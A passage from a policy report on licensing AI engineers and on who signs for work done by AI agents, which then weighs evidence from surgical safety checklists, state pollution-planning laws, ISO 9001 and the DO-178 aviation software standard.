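| What protects an engineer who refuses | Professional standards and the employer's fear of malpractice claims | Not specified | A legal bar on dismissing the engineer for doing the duty |

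No legislature is known to have considered licensing AI engineers in 2025 or 2026. A witness mentioned Sharma's paper on the idea at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

Recent bills mostly regulate organisations. The AI bills that California's legislature passed in 2026 apply to employers, online platforms, healthcare providers and AI developers, among others, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) describes two proposals from the same year that would set standards for independent assessments of AI systems. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced another bill, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator,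 introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as an attempt to slow AI development.

Two House members released a draft bill in June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban might cover a state law requiring model developers to hire licensed engineers. Texas could license software engineers in 1998 without asking Congress, but a state that wanted to license AI engineers might have to wait until the ban expired.

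### Unsettled standards and unclear boundaries

A licensing board needs to know what competent work looks like. In *AI Malpractice*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi asks whether courts should hold people who build AI models to a professional standard. According to Sharma's summary, Choi is sceptical because the field is young and its members disagree about good practice. The ACM said something similar about software in 2000.

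Sharma replies that the disagreement is a reason to organise the profession, because shared standards develop once a profession has to write them. She also thinks some mistakes are already clear. For example, no competent engineer would use data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. In her earlier article, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), she says that some people build models without a basic grasp of the statistics involved. An exam could screen them out.

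This is a good reply for ordinary AI products, where many failures come from known mistakes. It is weaker for the most capable models, whose developers may understand statistics well and still not know how to rule out a dangerous behaviour. Malpractice law could make this worse. If every company releases models after the same inadequate tests, those tests are the customary practice, and an engineer who follows it has a defence. To prevent this, the guidelines would have to require more than companies already do.

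The board would also have to decide what counts as building AI. Sharma is sure that training a model does, but leaves open whether assembling the data or testing the model does. She would let the board decide and revise its answer over time, as has happened in medicine, where nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once did. This avoids writing a bad definition into law. But Canadian regulators have struggled to define software engineering in a similar way, and the decision matters far more if unlicensed people can't do the work.

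Her exemption for research also leaves a gap. A company could train a model as an experiment, without having to involve a licensed engineer in choosing the data and the training method, and decide months later to sell it. Requiring approval before a sale would close part of this gap, though changing the model may be expensive by then.

### Large teams and their managers

Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and Hadley notes that investigators can rarely trace an AI failure to one person or action. Sharma proposes using the engineer's seal to assign responsibility. She cites the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The lead engineer argued that each engineer was responsible for their own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer who seals the final design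 is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all the work on it, from the choice of data to the last safety test.

The rule settles whom to punish, but it doesn't give that person the knowledge to find the fault. Nobody sealed Columbia Gas's plans for South Union Street, but an engineer asked to do so would have had a map that left out the sensing lines. The AI Architect plan handles this better because it requires approvals at several stages, and a different specialist could give each one. It would still need a way to catch problems missed between stages, as the sensing lines were missed between departments.

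A licence also won't help much if engineers have no say in releases. Hadley quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who writes that "developers will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". Mittelstadt also observes that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, whose interests a doctor puts first. Sharma accepts that executives set budgets and deadlines, but argues that hospital executives do too, and their plans still have to allow doctors to practise properly.

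The comparison with hospitals works only if the company can't bypass an engineer who refuses. In Sharma's example, Meta's engineers decline to publish a model. A manager could upload the files instead, unless the law reserves that task for licensed engineers. Even then, the manager could look for another licensed engineer willing to approve the release. NiFhaolain and colleagues would make it unlawful to dismiss an engineer for carrying out a professional duty, which would help, but the company could still move the engineer to another project. A stronger rule would require the company to record each refusal and show it to the next person it asks to sign.

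### Entry barriers and engineers abroad

Licensing can protect people already in a profession from competition. Sharma concedes this and mentions that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She still thinks licensing individuals is less harmful to competition than licensing companies or models. A large company can afford lawyers to get it through a complicated approval process, but a start-up may not be able to.

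The proposal includes several safeguards. The government would fund the board properly, appoint enough outsiders to balance the practising engineers, and perhaps let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. Antitrust law would be another check, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that licensing boards can face antitrust claims when the state doesn't actively supervise them. These safeguards would have to prevent problems already seen in medical boards, which often lack the staff to monitor doctors and in some cases have made it harder to enter the profession than safety requires. The safeguards also weaken a central argument for the plan, that engineers understand AI better than officials do and should regulate themselves.

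A national licence would not cover engineers in other countries, who can build AI products that people use everywhere. Sharma mentions the technology's reach across borders mainly as a reason to prefer a federal board to 50 state ones. A federal board would stop an American company from avoiding the rules by moving to a more lenient state, but not from hiring engineers overseas. The European Union partly addresses this problem for some professions. NiFhaolain and colleagues note that when one member state restricts or bans a professional, its regulator must sometimes notify regulators in the others. This works among countries that license the same profession, but Black Marble, in the revised version of its post, found no plans to license software engineers in Britain or the EU.

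To help regulate AI systems built abroad, a country could let anyone develop them but require a locally licensed engineer to approve each one before a company sells it there. That engineer would need records of the work done abroad, which developers might refuse to hand over. The rule would also do little about models that people can download and run themselves.

### Signing for work by AI agents

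AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the coding and research at AI companies. Sharma's plan assumes that engineers make the important technical decisions. If agents make more of those decisions instead of engineers, licensing them controls less of the work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licences certify human judgment because it used to be scarce. Licensing systems have no way to specify what a credential means when its holder did not do the work.

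Engineers have always signed for work that others did under their close supervision, but AI agents can produce more work than an engineer has time to check. If agents make 600 changes to a model's training code in a day and each takes ten minutes to check, an engineer would need 100 hours to check them all. A signature certifying that the engineer had examined the work would therefore usually be false.

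*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* suggests making licence holders strictly liable for AI output that they sign, which means they would have to pay for harm it caused even if they had been careful. This would go well beyond Sharma's plan, in which an engineer who followed accepted practice has a defence. The damages could also be more than one person could pay. If a release had a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, the expected cost would be $5 million, so the engineer would need an employer or insurer to cover it. An insurer would want to know how the company had tested the system, and its conditions for cover might do more for safety than the engineer's licence.

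A third possibility is that the engineer approves how the agents work. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), which calls on Brazil's engineering councils and other bodies to write guidance on AI, starts from the position that AI tools can't be moral or legal agents. It concludes that the engineer must review the final output and also oversee the objectives, assumptions, intermediate decisions, checks on the result and conditions under which the tools run. At an AI company, this could mean deciding what agents may change without permission, which tests their work must pass and when a person must step in.

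This seems the most realistic meaning for a signature, but it makes a personnel requirement similar to a process requirement. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* goes further and proposes that auditors certify the workflow, perhaps by adapting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. If an auditor can check the tests and permissions directly, the engineer's licence adds a named person to hold responsible and someone with the authority to stop a release.

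AI agents could also weaken that authority. An engineer who refuses an order today has some bargaining power because the company needs the engineer's skills. Once agents can do the same work, the company can carry on without the engineer unless the law requires a licensed person to approve the release.

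## Surgical checklists and pollution planning

Surgeons need a licence to practise, but licensed surgical teams still forget antibiotics and skip sponge counts. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safer surgery, and a Harvard-led group turned them into a 19-item checklist. Some hospitals adopted it voluntarily and others under government orders. Researchers counted deaths before and after adoption in both settings and found very different results.

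### Three pauses in an operation

The surgical team pauses three times to go through the checklist. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm aloud who the patient is, what the operation is and that the patient has agreed to it. They check that someone has marked the correct part of the body and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

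The team pauses again just before the first incision. Everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the likely duration and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

The last pause comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse reads out the name of the procedure, confirms the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, and checks the label on any specimen. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

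Some of these items are easy to verify afterward. For example, the patient's notes show when a nurse gave an antibiotic. It is much harder to tell whether the surgeon's briefing was a real conversation or a few mumbled words, because the tick on the form looks the same in both cases.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms for the study. A full-time data collector first recorded what happened to patients without the checklist, following each one until discharge, for up to 30 days. The researchers then told each hospital where its care fell short and helped it introduce the checklist, with lectures, a video and a visit. This took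 between a week and a month, and data collection resumed in the first week of use.

The study covered 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. All were aged 16 or over, and none were having heart surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. If the checklist had no effect, a difference in deaths this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

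The evidence was weaker in rich countries. At the four hospitals there, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from roughly 18 deaths to 11. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The fall in complications at those hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%, was a much clearer result.

Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, including the oximeter, the antibiotics and the sponge count. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after it. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The fall in infections is easy to explain, because antibiotics are known to prevent them.

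At another hospital, teams took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the study could not measure how often they took place. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

### Ontario's requirement

In 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist (109,341 operations) with those in three months afterward (106,360). *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review of 13 studies, lists it as the largest of them.

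The table shows each rate with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true rate. Haynes and colleagues did not publish intervals for these rates, so the intervals shown for their study are approximate, calculated from the rates and the number of patients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% (1.1 to 1.9) | 0.8% (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% (0.66 to 0.76) | 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) |
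| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% (10.0 to 12.0) | 7.0% (6.2 to 7.8) |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) | 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) |

The studies' complication rates are not directly comparable, because Ontario's came from administrative records rather than trained observers at each hospital. Deaths are easier to count consistently than complications.

Ontario's fall in deaths was not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death fell by 9%, with a confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the measured difference was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months. But the study rules out anything like the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

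### Why the results differed

Haynes and colleagues had no control group, so improvements already under way could have inflated their result. They argued that deaths and complications rarely change so much in under a year, and that American surgical data for 2007 showed no similar fall. But the hospitals also received training, feedback on their weaknesses and a good deal of attention, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the checklist. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, which makes it less likely that people were simply more careful when watched.

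The lack of a control group can't fully explain the gap, because Urbach and colleagues also compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist. If surgery had been getting safer everywhere at the pace seen in the eight hospitals, Ontario's death rate should have fallen sharply too.

Another explanation is that Ontario's teams filled in the form without pausing as it required. The hospitals themselves reported using the checklist in about 98% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in a commentary published with the study that the true figure must have been much lower. A hospital that admitted to skipping the checklist would have looked worse in public than one that reported always using it.

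Inspectors who read only a hospital's records can greatly overestimate how well its surgical teams follow a checklist. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checklist every time. On average, the teams carried out 4 of its 13 items, and no team carried out all of them.

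Ontario may also have measured too soon, because three months is a short time for thousands of people to change how they work. The eight hospitals improved in as short a time, but they had outside help and introduced the checklist in a few operating rooms, while Ontario was changing practice across a province.

### Scotland and South Carolina

*Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) covers a longer period, with data on 6.8 million hospital admissions for surgery between 2000 and 2014. The death rate fell from 0.76% to 0.46%. It had barely changed before hospitals began introducing the checklist in 2008, then fell by 0.069 percentage points a year until 2010, and more slowly after that. Patients admitted without surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general probably doesn't explain the fall.

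These figures support the view that the Ontario study was too short. At Scotland's fastest pace, the death rate would fall by about 0.03 points in six months, little more than half of the 0.06-point difference that Urbach and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. But Scotland also launched a national patient safety programme in the same year, and some of its measures against infections and other dangers would have helped surgical patients in particular.

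*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compared 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a checklist programme with 44 that did not. Every hospital in the state could join. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the programme's twelve steps included adapting the checklist to local needs, trying it on a small scale, and watching and coaching teams as they used it.

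| Deaths within 30 days of surgery | 2010 | 2013 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | −0.54 |
| 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% | +0.21 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of −0.75 points, or about 22% fewer deaths. The two groups had similar trends before the programme began. The 14 hospitals performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, so the effect is large enough to matter statewide.

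The result fits the idea that how teams use a checklist matters more than whether they fill it in. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who worked on the original checklist, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists won't reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". But hospitals that finish a voluntary twelve-step programme may have unusually determined managers, who could have made other improvements at the same time. The study compares these hospitals with ones that didn't complete the programme, some of which may also have used a checklist.

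Coaching doesn't always measurably reduce deaths, either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that used team training, monitoring and coaching and covered 6,935 patients. The death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after, although infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. AHRQ PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist-based surgical safety collaborative* reports that randomised trials have found that checklists reduce deaths and complications, while results in everyday practice have been mixed.

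The studies suggest that the checklist saves lives when teams use it properly, though probably fewer in rich countries than the average across the eight hospitals. They give much less support to a rule that only requires hospitals to report using it. Ontario could have sent observers to a random sample of operations, which would have cost more than collecting forms but would have shown whether teams paused as the checklist requires.

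### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, and to file public reports on their progress. The factories did not have to carry out the plans, so the laws are a good test of whether planning changes anything by itself.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that isn't obliged to carry out its plan will still do so if the plan turns out to be profitable. A factory that has to trace where it loses solvent, for example, may discover that a tighter seal would pay for itself. Another factory may find only expensive fixes, file its plan and change nothing. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, point out that this can keep costs down, because the factories that can cut pollution most cheaply make most of the cuts.

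Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the laws with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme that has made large plants publish their yearly releases of certain chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported releases were falling across the country, so Bennear compared the changes at plants under the planning laws in the 14 states with those at plants elsewhere, taking account of differences between the plants, the states' other regulations and the environmental views of their residents.

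Stavins and Miller report that plants required to make pollution plans reduced their releases by 30% more than plants that weren't. The plants that had to plan were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, such as by changing a production process. The effect reportedly faded about six years after a state adopted its law, perhaps because plants found their cheapest improvements in the first few rounds of planning, leaving less to gain from later rounds. Managers may also have begun copying the previous plan.

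Requiring companies to publish figures without also requiring them to plan seems to have done less, at least in one industry. Stavins and Miller found that chlorine plants required to report their releases were no more likely than others to adopt a cleaner technology, or to close if they used an older, dirtier one. The planning laws required both plans and public progress reports, so Bennear's result can't show how much of the fall came from each.

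### Pollution that disappeared from the records

Plants report their own releases to the inventory, and a plant doesn't have to report a chemical if it uses less than a set amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one, and its use of the other falls just below the threshold. Its reported releases drop from 1,000 pounds to 495, even though it may still be releasing almost 1,000.

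A companion study used data from Massachusetts, where plants must report their use of each chemical as well as their releases. When a plant stopped reporting a chemical, the state invited it to explain why, and about a third of plants did. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often plants had gone below the threshold but were still using the chemical. They concluded that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in the state's releases.

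That 40% is an upper limit, because it assumes that each plant kept releasing as much of the chemical as it last reported. Nor does it mean that 40% of Bennear's effect is false, because plants in states without planning laws faced the same federal thresholds, so some of the error cancels out in the comparison. The error wouldn't cancel out if the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to go below the threshold. A law that requires a plan for every chemical above the threshold gives them one, because a plant can avoid planning for a chemical by using slightly less of it.

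A later paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), found a smaller effect, though for a different mix of policies. It estimated that state pollution prevention programmes in general, which included technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, reduced releases by 11% to 15%. The study followed nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and used only chemicals whose reporting thresholds had not changed.

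Bui and Kapon also found that fees and penalties affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This suggests that a plant's paperwork is more likely to reflect what the plant does if someone can check it against the plant's pollution. They found that ideas also spread between states, mainly among plants in the same industry. If plants in states without planning laws copied improvements from plants that had to plan, Bennear's comparison would understate the benefit.

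### ISO 9001 and worker injuries

The planning laws specified which problem factories had to work on, while ISO 9001, the quality management standard, largely leaves that choice to the company. The standard requires a company to set quality objectives, document its processes, check the results and correct what goes wrong. Auditors certify the management system rather than the products, so a company that consistently makes mediocre products can still be certified.

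Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied whether ISO 9001 also affected workers. The standard might reduce injuries, because orderly procedures leave less room for accidents, or increase them, if it made work more repetitive or managers more concerned with output. Using a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, they matched those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't.

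The companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and pay grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. The standard may have prevented minor injuries but not the serious ones that account for most of the cost. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. A company that seeks certification may already expect to grow, perhaps because a large customer has promised it orders if it is certified.

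ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, takes the same approach. A company sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks, documents its controls and corrects problems. An auditor then certifies the management system rather than any particular AI model. The EU AI Act's quality management duties and the process standards for aviation software also rely on documented procedures. Levine and Toffel's results are a reason not to expect large safety gains from certification alone. But worker safety was not the main purpose of ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 has a more direct way to reduce harm because it requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect people.

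## Aviation software: process level compared with programming language

Companies that write software for airliners follow a much more detailed process standard than ISO 9001. RTCA, an American body of manufacturers, regulators and other aviation experts, published it as DO-178 in 1982. The 1992 version, DO-178B, became the norm worldwide, and DO-178C followed in 2011. The standard lists what developers must show about their software but lets them choose the programming language, whereas the American military for a time required Ada. In the 1990s, a British review of code for a military transport aircraft seemed to show that the language mattered a great deal and that the strictness of the process hardly mattered.

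The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its safety regulations. Under the FAA's *AC 20 115D*, a company that uses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software's level.

### From hazard to software level

Engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped or did the wrong thing, and the worst effect determines the software's level. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives at each level of DO-178B. The examples in the table come from Aerospace Testing International.

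| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | Flight controls | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to cope | Brakes | 65 |
| C | Major | Flight management | 57 |
| D | Minor | Maintenance data recorder | 28 |
| E | None | In-flight entertainment | None |

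One objective is to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For some objectives, someone outside the development team must do the checking, and there are more of these objectives at the higher levels.

Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none occurs in the lifetime of a whole fleet. Rushby shows what failure rate this requires. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

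Running one copy of a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so developers can't show by testing alone that it is reliable enough. Instead, DO-178B calls for evidence that the code is correct. As Rushby points out, researchers have paid little attention to why meeting more of the standard's objectives should make failures rarer.

### Test coverage at Level A

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level B, the tests must make every decision in the code come out true at least once and false at least once. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

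Take a simplified rule from the Airbus A320, which allows reverse thrust only if the left wheels and the right wheels both carry weight. Three tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 2 | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | No | Yes | Blocked |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the right wheels, so they show that the right wheels affect the result. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the left. For Level B, a developer could use test 1 and a test with no weight on either side. Both would pass even if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", but tests 2 and 3 would expose the mistake. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests under MC/DC, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

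According to Rushby, MC/DC also pushes developers to write detailed requirements, because tests based on vague ones won't reach every branch of the code. He adds that it reveals code that no requirement calls for. DO-178B is mainly a process requirement, but the MC/DC rule names a metric, so it is a tool requirement within a process standard.

Engineers have doubted that MC/DC is worth its cost. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a survey in which 59% of respondents said it rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. Three-quarters called the time and cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. But some of the benefit may come earlier, when developers write clearer requirements because they know they must meet the coverage rule.

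### Why tools need approval

Software tools can do some of this checking, but a faulty tool may miss the same error every time, and nobody may notice if the company has stopped reviewing code by hand. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, a company that relies on a tool to meet an objective and doesn't check its output must therefore qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works.

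How much evidence the company needs depends on the harm the tool could do. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, could insert an error into the aircraft's software. Qualifying a compiler is so demanding that companies usually test the finished program thoroughly instead. DO-178B required less evidence for tools that could miss an error but not insert one.

DO-178C added a middle category for tools that check software, when a company uses their results to justify skipping other work. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* gives the example of a tool that shows a program never calls itself. The developer might then remove the program's safeguards against running out of stack memory. If the tool was wrong, the program could run out of stack memory with no safeguard in place.

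### The C-130J review

Before the first Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft arrived, Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned outside engineers to examine the safety-critical software (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The engineers used static analysis, which examines code without running it and can find, for example, a path on which a program uses a value before setting it.

Andy German, who worked for the defence company QinetiQ, and a colleague described the lessons of this kind of review in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001). German also published anomaly rates in the journal CrossTalk (2003), in an article on military aircraft software in general. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the review teams, wrote in *OpenSSL Bug* (Daniels, 2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that these figures were results from the C-130J.

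Two companies, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, each analysed about half the code. They looked only at Levels A and B because checking everything would have cost too much. The programs in German's article ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, fuel, brakes and anti-icing equipment. SPARK, the language with the lowest rate, is a restricted form of Ada that leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse.

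| Anomalies per thousand lines | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

Daniels gives the same figures, 4 for the best program and 500 for the worst, but he was quoting the article, so he doesn't independently confirm them. He also recalls that only one program was in SPARK, although German wrote that the language "consistently" achieved its low rate.

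German did not define "anomaly". Daniels (2019) reports in *Thorough Test Suite?* that the reviewers used about seven categories, ranging from a defect that could cause a catastrophe to a spelling mistake in a document. This helps explain how a program could have one anomaly for every two lines of code.

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for every program, the worst program would have had one such anomaly per 200 lines and the SPARK program one per 25,000. But German published only the overall share, and the proportion of spelling mistakes may have varied widely between programs.

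### No difference between Levels A and B

German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. He concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves faults that static analysis can find. The National Research Council described the software as already certified and suggested that MC/DC did little to find serious defects.

Daniels disputes this because most of the code had not yet been through the full DO-178B checks. Lockheed was short of time, so the reviewers received many programs before formal testing. If he is right, the comparison can't show whether MC/DC works, because Level A and Level B code might well look alike before developers apply the stricter test.

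Martyn Thomas, one of the editors of the National Research Council's report, wrote in the same email discussion that if the data were as poor as Daniels said, the article was grossly misleading and "certainly misled me" (Thomas, 2019, *Thorough Test Suite?*).

*SPARK A successful contribution to the Lockheed C130-J Hercules II*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, gives a conflicting account. It says that Aerosystems carried out its analysis after certification and found significant safety-critical errors in Level A code. Daniels accepts that some of the programs may have completed the process. He was writing from memory about two decades later and had a professional interest in DO-178B, while Praxis had a commercial interest because it sold SPARK's tools. Records showing which checks each program had passed before the review could settle the dispute, but neither side published any.

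The comparison would be weak even if all the code had been certified. The two levels share 65 of their 66 objectives, so code developed to either level should have a similar anomaly rate. Counting every kind of anomaly could also hide a difference in safety. Suppose a Level B program has 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 affect safety. If the extra Level A testing removed all 10, the total would fall only to 990. A useful comparison would have counted safety-related anomalies separately.

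### Did the language make the difference?

SPARK code is likely to contain fewer errors because the language's rules let a tool detect certain mistakes before anyone runs the program. Praxis describes a coding error that Lockheed's testers had failed to diagnose in a week but that engineers found within minutes of converting the code to SPARK.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. Praxis claimed that SPARK had a tenth of Ada's error rate, and Ada a tenth of C's. In German's figures, average Ada code had about six times as many anomalies as SPARK, and average C code had between one and seven times as many as Ada. Automatically generated Ada had almost as few anomalies as SPARK.

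The suppliers also differed, and Daniels recalls larger differences between them than between languages. He analysed the worst C program himself and found that its code didn't match its design, and its design didn't match its requirements. He later learned that the supplier had never made safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write it. The rate of 500 is therefore probably due more to the supplier than to C.

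The SPARK program ran the aircraft's mission computer, which mostly passed information between other devices. Praxis describes the program's many functions as independent of one another and simple to specify, which may not be true of a flight control program. Lockheed also gave its programmers better specifications than most have, in precise mathematical tables based on the work of David Parnas, who had argued for licensing software engineers. Daniels believes Lockheed later proved mathematically that the code matched the tables, though the brochure says it originally did not.

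Another possible explanation is that the programmers who used SPARK were more skilled. Ellims (2019) raised this possibility in *Thorough Test Suite?*. The measurements may also have favoured SPARK. The reviewers checked the mission computer with the SPARK Examiner, which Lockheed had already used during development, so Lockheed had probably fixed much of what the tool could find. They checked the other programs with a different tool.

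A fairer test would have several teams of similar skill write the same program in each language. To compare the process levels, *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) suggests an experiment using existing software. One team would check it to Level D. Another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A, counting the defects found at each step and the effort needed to find them.

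Microsoft's experience with security offers a somewhat cleaner comparison of tools with certification because it involves two versions of one product. The National Research Council reports that Windows 2000's security evaluation took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft instead used static analysis tools and studied likely attacks during development. Even before it was evaluated, Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, which the evaluation did not examine closely. This supports using such tools, but that evaluation focused much less on code than DO-178B does.

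### The safety record

DO-178B has a much better record than its critics' figures might suggest. Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that they know of no airliner destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements. By then, the standard had been in use for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were flying.

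It is hard to say how much of this record is due to the standard. Rushby notes that the industry has a few experienced companies, changes its designs slowly and investigates accidents thoroughly. Pilots also recover from software faults. In 2005, a software flaw on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth let a computer use data from a sensor that had already failed. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet on its own before the pilot regained control and returned to Perth.

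Rushby offers a rough way to separate the standard's contribution from that of testing. He calls software "perfect" if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it is in use. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

He suggests, based on known incidents, that recent aircraft software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Manufacturers test whole aircraft extensively, and this testing alone might show that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so Level A may provide confidence that only about one program in 10,000 is imperfect. That would be impressive, but far short of the one in a billion that the standard would have to deliver without testing. Both inputs are guesses, because companies don't publish their defect data.

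Most of the failures that do occur come from the requirements. In 1993 an A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed reverse thrust until both sets of main wheels carried weight. The software met its requirements, and a program with the same rule could pass all three tests in the table above.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. In each accident the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the software met its requirements but that the requirements were unsafe.

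Verification under DO-178C checks whether the code meets the software requirements, and whether those requirements agree with the ones for the larger system. A tester could give MCAS a high angle-of-attack reading, see it push the nose down and correctly record a pass. MC/DC would show that each condition in the code had its intended effect, but not that the sensor reading was correct. Writing MCAS in SPARK would have implemented the same dangerous function more reliably.

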